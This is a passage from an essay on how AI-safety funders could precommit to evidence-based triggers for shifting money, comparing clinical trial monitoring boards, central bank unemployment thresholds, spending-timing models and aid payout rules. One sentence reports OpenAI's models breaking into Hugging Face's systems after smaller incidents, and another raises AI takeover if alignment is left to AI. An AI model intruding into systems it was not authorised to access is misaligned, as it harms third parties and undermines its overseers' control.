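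Executives can decide fastest and know the most, but they are usually judging their own work. In the worked example, a funder's average loss was more than twice as large when it decided for itself when to use its escape clause as when an impartial adjudicator decided. Karnofsky felt similar pressure at Anthropic, where an adverse finding could have stopped the company's work. Executives are better suited to deciding on small steps they can reverse, such as the first 5% in the two-step clause.

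A board has more distance, but OpenAI's case shows that a board's formal powers may mean little without people to exercise them. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. This is good evidence that it does more than approve whatever it receives. But Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's members serve part-time and found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In July 2026, after a series of smaller incidents, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the smaller incidents.

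The people on the committee's parent board have divided duties too. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that all but two of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears this could favour speed over caution. Most charities have no such shares, but a funder's directors may sit on the boards of its grantees. The funder's board should at least exclude those directors from a ruling that affects them.

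Outside panels depend on what they are allowed to see. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four research organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics told NPR the terms fell well short of this. The four groups cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

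Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) Assessors who need the approval of the company they are assessing are hard to call independent, however capable they are. But OpenAI has security reasons for checking who enters its offices, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

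Some of Apollo's terms are better than its critics suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the agreement as saying that OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be cut, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this right to explain the conditions of its work is essential to the pilot. A funder's panel should have the same right. The funder can open its own files to the panel but not OpenAI's, and readers need to know when a ruling rests on public evidence alone.

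A named data source avoids some of these problems because the people who produce it measure models without regard to the funder's budget, but they may still depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

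OpenAI has little reason to suppress a figure just because one foundation would move some grants in response, but it would have more reason if many funders or a government tied large decisions to it. A data source can also fail without outside pressure, as METR's three estimates show. A clause that relies on a data source therefore needs a person to decide whether the trigger has fired when the source publishes conflicting figures or stops publishing.

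A funder can act when a forecasting platform declares that an event has happened, in which case the platform's staff decide whether the trigger has fired and have to interpret the question's wording. It can also act when the forecast itself passes some level, such as a 50% chance of AGI within two years. OpenAI could have used a forecast like this to make its Charter's trigger less dependent on its own opinion.

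Forecasts respond to many kinds of evidence, so they are useful when no single measurement is enough. But forecasters have mostly the same public information as the funder's staff, and many may come from the same social circles. When a question has few participants, the forecast can also jump after one or two people change their minds, and grantees who know that money depends on the forecast could try to move it. Requiring the forecast to stay above the trigger level for a month would filter out some of these jumps but would also delay the response by a month.

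### Data monitoring committees

Medicine has long used written triggers that people apply with judgment. In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee reviews the results while the trial is running. Its members are typically doctors and statisticians who have no part in running the trial and no financial stake in the treatment. They can compare results between treatment groups, while the sponsor and the treating doctors usually can't. Before the committee sees any comparison, it agrees with the sponsor on when it will review the results and on statistical boundaries for recommending an early stop.

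The boundaries correct for the extra false alarms that come from checking repeatedly, a problem funders also face. With a single test at the usual 5% level, a useless treatment has a 5% chance of looking effective or harmful by luck. If the committee applies the same test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false result rises to about 14%. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries therefore require much stronger evidence early on. With five looks, the first requires a difference of about 4.6 standard errors and the last about 2.0, close to the 1.96 of a single test.

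The words "for any model" in the 24-hour clause can lead to the same error. Suppose METR tests eight models in a year, none has a true time horizon above 24 hours, and each estimate has a 10% chance of exceeding 24 hours by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 24 hours is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Requiring two models above 24 hours would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. The funder would probably have to wait longer for a true alarm, though, so it should use the stricter version only for the larger part of the budget.

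Committees use the boundaries as guides. They may recommend continuing a trial after a promising result crosses one, for example to learn whether the benefit lasts, and they may recommend stopping for a danger nobody foresaw. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but it would have difficulty explaining to regulators why it ignored its own committee.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, ran a trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women after menopause. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial in May 2002, about three years early, because breast cancer cases had crossed the written boundary for harm and an index combining several serious diseases also indicated that the risks outweighed the benefits. A funder could copy this by pairing its threshold with a second, broader measure. In June, METR's judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond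 the state of the art would have counted against firing the trigger.

Independent committees can still get bad results from a written rule. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after a planned analysis by an independent committee suggested that they would fail. Later that year, Biogen announced that, with more data, one of the trials had met its main goal. The analysis had assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials, but their results were diverging. Experts later disputed whether the drug helped patients, so the early stop may not have harmed patients much, but it left confusing evidence that nobody could fully resolve.

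A funder can copy this arrangement only partly. A monitoring committee has figures that nobody else can see, from an experiment designed to answer one question. A funder's committee would mostly read the same reports as everyone else, about AI models that companies tested under changing conditions. Members without a stake would also be harder to find, because many people who understand AI evaluations work for developers, evaluators or groups that the funder supports. One solution is to pair a specialist who receives no money from the funder with a trial statistician who has never worked in AI safety. They could meet every three months and recommend a ruling, which the board would have to accept or reject in writing before the clause's 60-day deadline.

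The funder could also limit what the committee knows about the consequences. Members ruling on whether a time horizon had passed 24 hours would have less reason to favour either answer if they didn't know which programmes would lose money. They would still need to know why the funder cares about the threshold, or they couldn't resolve a case like GPT-5.6 Sol. The funder could explain this to them and keep the budget changes in a separate document, as long as it hasn't already published the whole plan.

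## What publishing a list of triggers risks and gains

If a funder publishes its plan, it can no longer hide the budget consequences from the committee that decides whether a trigger has been met. Developers, grantees and political opponents also learn what the funder is watching for.

Publishing the triggers lets outsiders hold the funder to its word. If the 24-hour clause is public, any donor, not just insiders, can tell when the 60 days have run out. Grantees can also prepare, with a policy group planning whom it would hire and a research group looking for other donors before it loses a grant. Other funders can decide early whether to take over funding the research.

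A published trigger also makes a later change of position look less opportunistic. If Coefficient Giving had published a trigger in early 2025 for an increase of a specific size, and that trigger had later been met, the organization could have shown that the evidence was enough to justify the increase without the prospect of new donors.

All of this holds only if people read such a plan, understand it and believe it. Central banks have tested whether people do, and economists have measured the results.

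### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

A central bank usually stimulates the economy by cutting its short-term interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, rates in several countries were already close to zero. Central banks could still make longer loans cheaper by announcing that short-term rates would stay low for years, if lenders believed them. Economists call such announcements forward guidance.

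In 2008, the US Federal Reserve used vague wording about how long it would keep its interest rate near zero. It started giving dates in 2011, and eventually said it expected to keep the rate there until at least mid-2015. On 12 December 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep the rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, it forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead, and people's longer-term expectations of inflation stayed stable. It considered these conditions consistent with the mid-2015 date. In its projections from the same month, 13 of 19 policymakers expected the first rate rise in 2015.

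The Bank of England followed in August 2013, announcing that it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) lists three exceptions, called "knockouts". The guidance would lapse if the Bank thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months, if the public's inflation expectations drifted from the target, or if a separate committee found that low rates threatened financial stability in a way regulators couldn't contain. The Bank chose unemployment because the figure is fairly steady, statisticians seldom revise it much, and the public understands it. It also stressed that 7% was a "threshold" and not a "trigger", meaning that the Bank would reconsider the rate at that point but might well leave it unchanged.

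Both banks therefore promised not to act before a certain point, whereas the 24-hour clause commits a funder to act at that point. A funder that copied the banks would write, "We will not cut long-run research while METR's time horizon is below 24 hours." This would give its research grantees some security, but the funder could still ignore the evidence once the horizon reached 24 hours.

The forecasts behind the thresholds soon proved wrong. In August 2013, the Bank of England thought unemployment was as likely to reach 7% before the end of its forecast period, in the third quarter of 2016, as after it (*Inflation Report*, 2013). By November it had brought the expected date forward by 18 months and saw a two-in-five chance of reaching 7% by the end of 2014 (City A.M., *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*). The economist Costas Milas doubted the new forecast, arguing in *The Bank of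 England’s inflation report and what it means* (2013) that unemployment might not reach 7% until the second quarter of 2016. But it averaged 7.1% in the three months to November 2013.

The Bank of England had misjudged productivity. It expected workers to produce more as demand recovered, but companies met the demand by hiring, and almost half a million more people found work in about six months. Unemployment had nearly reached the threshold, which was supposed to indicate that the economy had little slack left, but the Bank's *Inflation Report* (2014) estimated in February that spare capacity was still worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP. A funder could face the same problem if time horizons passed 24 hours on METR's tasks while AI remained much less useful in real research.

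In the United States, 6.5% unemployment had also seemed "an eternity away", David Wessel of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the radio programme Marketplace (2014). By March 2014 the rate was 6.7%.

Neither bank wanted to raise rates yet, so both returned to describing their intentions in words. In February, the Bank of England said the economy had room to recover further before a rate rise, and that any increases would probably be gradual. In March, the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped the 6.5% figure and said it would consider a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial markets. It added that its intentions had not changed.

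Janet Yellen, the Federal Reserve's new chair, explained the decision in *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014). Policymakers had easily agreed on the threshold while unemployment was well above 6.5%, because they "wouldn't dream" of raising rates at that point unless inflation became a serious concern. As unemployment approached 6.5%, people wanted to know what the Fed would do next, and a single number wasn't enough to tell them. The Fed first raised its rate in December 2015, so the old mid-2015 date had been a better guide to the first increase than the threshold that replaced it.

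### Whether the guidance changed expectations

Listeners can hear guidance about interest rates as a forecast or as a promise. Campbell (2012) called the first kind "Delphic", after the Greek oracle, and the second "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. A forecast of low rates implies a weak economy, which may discourage people from spending. A funder's clause can be misread in the same way. Readers may take a 24-hour threshold to mean that the funder expects models to reach it soon, when the funder only wants to be ready if they do.

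The Fed's first date, announced in August 2011, had a large effect on expectations. Before the announcement, the large banks and brokers that trade directly with the Fed on average saw an 18% chance that the first rate rise would come in the second half of 2013 or later. Afterwards they saw a 78% chance (Femia, Friedman and Sack, 2013, *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*). They also came to expect that, at any given rate of inflation, the Fed would wait for unemployment to fall further before raising rates. This suggests that they had learned something about the Fed's intentions and not only about its view of the economy.

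The evidence for thresholds is weaker. Filardo and Hofmann (2014), in *Forward guidance at the zero lower bound*, measured how financial markets moved on the day of each announcement. The market's expected interest rate two years ahead fell by more than 0.2 percentage points when the Fed introduced its first date, but barely moved when it announced the unemployment threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the Fed announced decisions about bond purchases at the same time. The Fed had also said that the threshold was consistent with its existing date, so traders had little to learn from the threshold.

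In Britain, market rates didn't fall when the Bank of England announced its threshold, and they rose over the following weeks. In the Bank's *Minutes September 2013* (2013), policymakers mention rising American rates and strong economic news as possible causes. They also suggest that some traders had expected a threshold below 7% or less strict knockouts. A month before announcing the threshold, the Bank had said that markets were expecting rates to rise too soon. Filardo and Hofmann found that this much vaguer statement lowered the expected rate two years ahead by more than 0.1 points.

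In two surveys of companies, 45% and 47% said the guidance had led them to expect low rates for longer, compared with 23% of households. About 90% of companies in the larger survey could pick the guidance from a list of options, but only about a fifth of households could. Both company surveys were voluntary, and the Bank's regional staff ran the larger one, so the figures may overstate how well the guidance worked. Still, the gap between companies and households is large enough to suggest that a published threshold mainly reaches people who have a reason to follow it.

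Professional forecasters took months to distinguish the Bank of England's 7% unemployment threshold from a trigger for raising interest rates. The Bank's *Minutes November 2013* (2013) record that most respondents to a Reuters survey expected the first rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. By late January 2014, economists in a Reuters poll expected unemployment to reach 7% that quarter but rates to rise only in the second quarter of 2015, five quarters later.

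### Why a nonprofit's words carry less weight

A central bank sets the short-term rate itself, so it can make its guidance come true. Traders who ignore the guidance may lose money, and they can respond to it within minutes. A safety funder controls only its own grants. If it announces that it will move a fifth of its budget to policy, an AI developer has little reason to change its plans, and no market price will show whether anyone believed the announcement.

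The comparison works better for grantees. A research group that gets most of its income from one funder depends on that funder's plans much as an indebted company depends on interest rates. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving could probably change what many groups do just by publishing a credible clause. It could then copy the Bank's survey by asking grantees to pick the clause from a list and say whether it had affected their hiring. If a small foundation published the same clause, hardly anyone but its own grantees might read it.

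A published threshold can also help people who don't depend on the organization. In December 2013, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the British government's official forecaster, compared its own forecast with the Bank of England's conditions, as its *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) describes. It could do this because the Bank had published figures. An evaluator or a rival funder could likewise check a safety funder's clause against their own forecasts and might find a mistake before the clause applied.

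### How publication can go wrong

A developer that knows the threshold could avoid triggering it without falsifying anything, by giving evaluators a weaker version of a model or delaying testing until after the funder had set its budget. An evaluator that hopes for policy grants would have the opposite incentive. People adjust to known thresholds when enough is at stake. For years, many French labour rules applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, and an unusually large number of firms had 49. But those firms avoided real costs by staying small, whereas a developer loses almost nothing when one foundation moves some grants. The risk for the 24-hour clause is therefore small unless many funders or a government adopt the same number.

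A more likely problem is that readers will treat everything below the threshold as safe. The Fed wanted borrowers to conclude that they needn't worry about higher rates while unemployment was above 6.5%, but a safety funder doesn't want a legislator to announce that even the people most worried about AI see no urgency until models reach 24 hours. The Bank of England tried to prevent a similar misreading by explaining that 7% was not the lowest unemployment it thought the economy could sustain. The November survey suggests that people take time to absorb such explanations. A funder can do better by publishing what it already does below the threshold. A clause that begins "We already spend 30% of our budget on policy, and will add 20 points if..." is much harder to quote as reassurance.

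An organization may also look alarmist if a trigger fires and no visible harm follows. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and critics still cite the episode as an example of exaggerated warnings. A funder can protect itself by stating its standard of proof beforehand. If it acts whenever the chance that the time horizon exceeds 24 hours is at least 20%, up to four in five of the decisions it makes near that threshold will turn out to be false alarms. Donors who know this from the start are less likely to count each one as a failure, though the general public probably won't read the explanation.

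Publishing a trigger can help opponents when the planned action is a campaign. Suppose an advocacy group announces that it will push for a licensing law as soon as an AI model carries out a serious cyberattack without human help. A trade association could prepare witnesses, advertisements and a weaker bill, and have the bill introduced the day after the attack. The group's best reply is that opponents of regulation already expect such campaigns, and that a credible threat of one might persuade some companies to accept rules earlier. That could be true for a politically strong group, but a weaker one would reveal its timing and gain little. Publishing triggers for moving grants between programmes carries much less of this risk, since such moves usually have no opponents.

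Grantees may describe their work to suit the trigger. Once the 24-hour clause is public, a group that studies alignment theory could start calling its papers "policy-relevant". Groups could also promote whichever benchmark results bring the trigger closer. Some of the shift towards policy would be useful, because the funder wants groups to develop policy skills before it needs them. To tell real preparation from relabelling, the funder can look at whom a group has hired and what it has produced. It can also base the trigger on an observation that none of its grantees measures.

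Finally, an organization that drops a published trigger may seem to be acting in bad faith, as Anthropic found when it released version 3.0 of its RSP. The central banks faced milder criticism. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, voted against the Fed's new wording. In the bank's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that the wording weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to its 2% inflation target and created uncertainty about policy. But he supported the part about keeping rates below normal for some time, and Yellen could plausibly say that the Fed's intentions had not changed.

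The banks had two advantages over Anthropic. They had said from the start that reaching the threshold wouldn't automatically lead to a rate rise. Their new guidance also pointed to low rates for longer, so borrowers who had relied on the old guidance lost nothing. A funder that dropped the 24-hour clause, however, would relieve its research grantees but give policy groups that had hired staff in expectation of the money a legitimate complaint. The funder could reduce the damage by promising those groups a notice period or paying some of the costs they took on because of the clause.

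### Between full publication and secrecy

A funder doesn't have to choose between publishing every clause and publishing none.

| Arrangement | Risks it removes or reduces | Benefits it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the process but not the thresholds | Nobody has a number to aim at or to mistake for a safety limit | Outsiders can't tell whether the funder ignored its own trigger |
| Share the full list with the board or trusted peers | Opponents and most grantees don't learn the thresholds or the timing, unless somebody leaks them | The public can't check the plan, and most grantees can't prepare |
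| Lodge a dated, sealed copy | Nobody outside can adjust to the plan before it opens | Grantees can't prepare, and nobody can enforce the plan in the meantime |

A funder could publish its process by announcing that a committee reviews evidence on AI capabilities every three months, can move money from research to policy, and will give grantees at least six months' notice before cutting their funding. Grantees would then know most of what they need to plan. The two central banks adopted roughly this approach in 2014, and Kocherlakota's objection applies here too, because a funder that promises to weigh many kinds of evidence can justify almost any decision afterwards.

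Trusted peers can spot bad thresholds and may object if the funder ignores a good one. But the chance of a leak rises with the size of the group. If each of ten readers independently has a 5% chance of leaking the list, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. AI safety is also a small field, so some of those peers will apply for the funder's money or advise people who do. Knowing the thresholds would give them an advantage over other applicants.

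The funder can seal a copy of its plan by leaving it with a lawyer or by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, but anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string and confirm that the funder hasn't changed it. The funder needs to add a long random code to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording of the 24-hour clause could try every plausible threshold until one matched.

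A sealed copy lets a funder prove later that it specified in advance what evidence would change its strategy, which helps rebut accusations of opportunism. But a funder could easily abuse this by sealing one plan to expand policy work and another to cut it, then opening only the plan that matched what it did. It could also leave an embarrassing plan sealed permanently. To prevent both, it should announce how many plans it has sealed and set a date for a third party to open all of them, whether or not any trigger has been met.

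A funder can choose a different arrangement for each clause. The 24-hour clause is a good candidate for full publication, because grantees need time to prepare and a developer would gain very little by gaming it. A clause that starts a political campaign is better kept sealed, since surprise may help the group more than giving its allies time to prepare. If Karnofsky gave a dated copy of his private conditions for a pause to someone outside Anthropic, he could still change his mind, but others could eventually see what he had thought before the evidence arrived.

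## Money held back for release on a trigger

The 24-hour clause moves money between two programmes that a funder already runs. A funder could go further and keep some money out of its budget until evidence shows that powerful AI is near. The reserve would earn returns in the meantime, and the funder would know more about what AI can do and which risks matter most when it spent the money. But new organizations take years to become useful, which is one reason Coefficient Giving is already spending much faster. If a funder waits too long, its money may no longer change much.

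### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, a single funder controls all the money meant for reducing risk from AI. Each year it decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. Research includes technical knowledge and trained safety researchers, while influence includes personal connections and laws. The more the funder has built up of each, the better prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The funder maximizes

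U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does the most good in the middle of the range. The discount rate, d, is 2% a year and allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The funder therefore tries to maximize the average chance of success across all the years when AGI might arrive.

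Several of the model's assumptions favor different timing for spending. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's growth in research, which favors spreading the money out. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, which favors buying it late, but its price rises as other groups compete for it, which favors buying it early.

Under the best schedules, funders spend between roughly 5% and 35% of their capital a year up to 2030. The highest rate applies if safety is hard and AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030. If safety is equally hard but AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050 instead, the rate is close to the bottom of the range. In an intermediate case, it is about 12%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%.

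All of these inputs date from October 2022, when the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. The model's starting capital of $4 billion was a share of an estimated $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a few weeks later. In the model, shorter timelines generally raise the best spending rate, and a smaller fortune lowers it. A funder in 2026 would have to rerun the model with its own figures.

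The model also has an optional "fire alarm". When it sounds, the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and spends a fixed fraction of its remaining money at a steady rate until AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer guessed that the alarm would sound six months before AGI and that the funder could spend only 10% of its money in that time. Their reasons for the low figure were that some assets are hard to sell, payments take time, and the funder might doubt the alarm, although the model has no false alarms.

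The range of 5% to 35% comes from runs without an alarm, so it can't be used to decide how much to keep for one. When Cook and Corlouer added the six-month alarm, the funder's score on U rose by 36%. A one-year alarm with 20% of the money spendable raised it by 56%. To their surprise, the alarm also increased the best rate of spending beforehand. But a month later Cook added a simulation that varied nearly all the inputs. In that simulation, the best constant rate with an alarm was 4% to 6% a year, and he thought it would probably be higher without one.

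A reader who commented on the model found what looked like an error in how it values spending after the alarm. The model raises spending to a power, 0.3 for research before the alarm and 0.05 afterwards, to represent returns that diminish faster in a crisis. Because the powers differ, the comparison between spending before and after the alarm depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends $100 million a year, counting in millions gives 100^0.3, or about 4.0, before the alarm and 100^0.05, or about 1.3, after it, so the money looks about a third as productive after the alarm. Counting in billions gives 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5, before and 0.1^0.05, or about 0.9, after, so the same money looks nearly twice as productive after the alarm.

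Cook replied that the main results leave out spending after the alarm. He also said he had counted the money in millions, which at least makes late spending less productive, as he intended. He planned to use the same exponent throughout and multiply the result by a constant. His defence applies to the 5% to 35% range but not to the gains of 36% and 56%, which depend on what the money achieves after the alarm.

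The same reader questioned the assumption of a single funder. If several donors control the money, each has to guess the others' plans to work out its own best schedule. That problem is now much more pressing because a great deal of new money may be coming.

### The dispute of 2026

In a July 2026 podcast conversation, the philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that donors should save most of their money to spend during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most of the work of improving AI and progress becomes far faster. Both work at Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for such a period. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes the conversation and describes it as early-stage research. MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who takes such a future seriously could plausibly multiply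 his money by 10 to 100, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. They also argue that AI could by then do the work of staff whom organizations now struggle to hire. They consider the case much weaker for small donors.

In August, Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a platform for funding charitable projects, published *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply to MacAskill. According to the reply, a draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%.

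Manifund's first argument against waiting is that other donors' wealth will grow just as fast. Many future donors already hold shares in Anthropic and OpenAI that they can't yet sell. Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If he waits until his investment has grown tenfold, he will have $10 billion to give. But the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from new donors will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, so his share will be only about 1%.

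The $100 billion is on the high side. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving estimated the coming philanthropic assets at perhaps $400 billion and thought a reasonable guess was that about 10% would be spent each year. That would be $40 billion a year, and the share from Manifund's donor would fall to about 2% of the total. The political theorist Rob Reich said that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At those rates the new donors would give $4 billion to $6 billion a year before any growth, and the Manifund donor's share would still fall, but only to 14% to 20%.

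Manifund also assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all funding. This makes sense for a contest such as an election, where one side's money offsets the other's, and Manifund gives American elections as an example of where to spend now. It makes less sense for research, because if a second donor pays for another laboratory, the first donor's laboratory still produces its results, although each may add less.

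Manifund also argues that people may have lost much of their influence by the time MacAskill wants to spend. It thinks that waiting until AI is much more capable and then giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would amount to letting AI take over. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees about the timing, arguing that by then either people will already have lost or things will be going well and money will be plentiful.

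Carol N (2026), who wrote Manifund's reply, later attributed the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that improving the future matters more than preventing extinction, because a future in which humanity survives could still be anywhere from mediocre to extremely good. In her view, a donor who agrees with him has reason to wait, since they may learn how to improve the future only once the explosion has begun, but a donor who mainly fears extinction has little reason to wait until the danger is greatest.

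The two sides disagree less about how donors should spend money now. MacAskill said that grants that help donors give more, faster and better at the crucial time will often look best. Manifund replied that most ordinary grants do this, because they start organizations and give donors practice, both of which take years. MacAskill also worries that his whole argument might fail if learning to give well at a large scale requires real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up.

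Holding the money is better than spending it now if q × g × v is greater than 1, where q is the chance that the funder releases the money in time, g is the factor by which the reserve grows, and v is the good that a dollar does after release compared with a dollar now. If the reserve grows tenfold and has a 50% chance of release in time, a dollar released later has to do more than a fifth as much good as a dollar spent now. MacAskill expects AI labour to keep v high, while Manifund expects new donors and the loss of human influence to make it very small.

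The value of q depends on the release condition. Forethought's summary says to spend "during the intelligence explosion" but names no observation that would show the explosion had begun. The evidence could easily be ambiguous. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, was so uncertain that a reserve set to open at a twofold speed-up would have needed an adjudicator to decide whether the condition had been met. To address the risk that donors' values change while they wait, the summary suggests that they could irrevocably give control of the money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. That would make the plan a precommitment, but the constitution would still have to specify when the foundation should spend.

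Manifund's schedule sets a date and a percentage, so a donor can follow it without anyone having to judge the state of AI. But the donor would give away the same share by the end of 2029 whether AI progress sped up or stalled. Manifund also doesn't say when to spend the other 50% to 70%.

### Cotra's "crunch time"

Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024, described a similar reserve in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She uses "crunch time" for the period after AI has automated most AI research but before it becomes too powerful to control. This might last about a year by default, though she would much prefer society to stretch it to ten or more. During that time, she wants as much AI labour as possible to go into protective work such as alignment research, patching software and defending against pandemics. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant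 money was paying for salaries, but she said that in a few years most of it might need to pay for running AI models instead.

Cotra describes what a funder should watch in more detail than Forethought's summary does. She thinks benchmark scores alone won't persuade anyone to sound the alarm, because models keep reaching the top of each benchmark without becoming a threat to the world. She would track the share of a developer's code changes that are both written and reviewed mostly by AI. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but it would come very late. She gives no threshold for either measure, and developers hold most of the data. Some would be reluctant to publish it because it could attract imitators if progress were fast or put off investors if it were slow.

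Even after a clear signal, the funder might not release the money. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined himself hesitating for fear of spending $10 billion on a false start. Cotra found that entirely plausible and added that the funder's procedures would get in the way. Grants at Open Philanthropy usually started with a junior staff member and passed through two to four layers of approval, a process poorly suited to deciding on $1 billion. Coefficient Giving has since shortened the process for typical grants, but a release this large would be far from typical.

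A developer with a large lead could also keep its best models to itself, leaving the funder with nothing to buy, or charge a very high price because it wanted the computing power for its own research. Cotra suggests that a funder could protect itself against high prices by holding shares in companies such as Nvidia, or by owning AI chips and renting them out until it needs them. This protection gives a safety funder a reason to invest in AI even if it doubts MacAskill's forecast of returns. But chips are of little use without permission to run the latest models on them. Cotra's best guess is that leading models will still be on sale when crunch time begins, but she is very unsure what happens afterwards.

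Some work needs funding before the reserve is released, because factories and stockpiles of protective equipment take a long time to build and AI may not speed that up much. For other work, Cotra proposes that the funder keep testing which of its grantees' tasks AI can do and spend more on AI services as the models improve. The funder would then be used to this kind of spending when crunch time arrived, and the final increase would be smaller.

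The developers have a version of the same plan. According to Cotra, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say publicly that they will rely more on AI for safety work as it improves, but none says what fraction of its AI labour it will redirect. She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies redirect too little. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 of them on safety while its competitors press it to stay ahead.

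### Triggers in humanitarian aid

Aid agencies have already released money on preset triggers. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries before an outbreak spread. The facility had an insurance window and a cash window. The insurance window paid out if an outbreak met written conditions. Investors who bought its bonds received interest but stood to lose their capital if those conditions were met. The cash window had no such conditions, and a steering body decided on each request.

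The journalist Karin Strohecker reported that the insurance window would pay $45 million once an Ebola outbreak had caused 250 deaths, with a further step at 750, but only if it had caused a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country. The outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, nearly all of them in Congo, and the insurance window paid nothing. Artemis, a trade publication on insurance-linked investments, noted that people working in development had criticized the facility for this.

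The cash window did pay out, giving $12 million in 2018 for an earlier Ebola outbreak in Congo's Équateur province. *World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry, puts the total for that response at $18 million. For the outbreak in the east, the steering body approved $20 million in February 2019 and another $30 million on 19 August, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility Pays Out Additional US$30 Million* (2019). Once the steering body agreed in May to release $10 million of the February sum, the money went out within three days.

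COVID-19 did meet the insurance conditions. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* records that an outside calculation agent ruled 11 weeks later, on 16 April, that the facility had to pay. On 27 April the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. According to the World Bank (2020), all of it had reached them by 30 September. The facility closed in April 2021.

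COVID-19 was already a global pandemic when the trigger fired, but the poorest countries then had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, so much of the money could still have arrived before the worst of their outbreaks. The transfers are harder to defend, because they took five and a half months from the agent's ruling, nearly all of the six months that Cook and Corlouer allow between the alarm and AGI.

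The United Nations used a different kind of trigger in Bangladesh that summer. It had agreed beforehand to release money if severe flooding was forecast along the Jamuna river. An early forecast started preparations, and a later, more reliable one triggered the aid. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households by mobile phone, a few days before the flood peaked.

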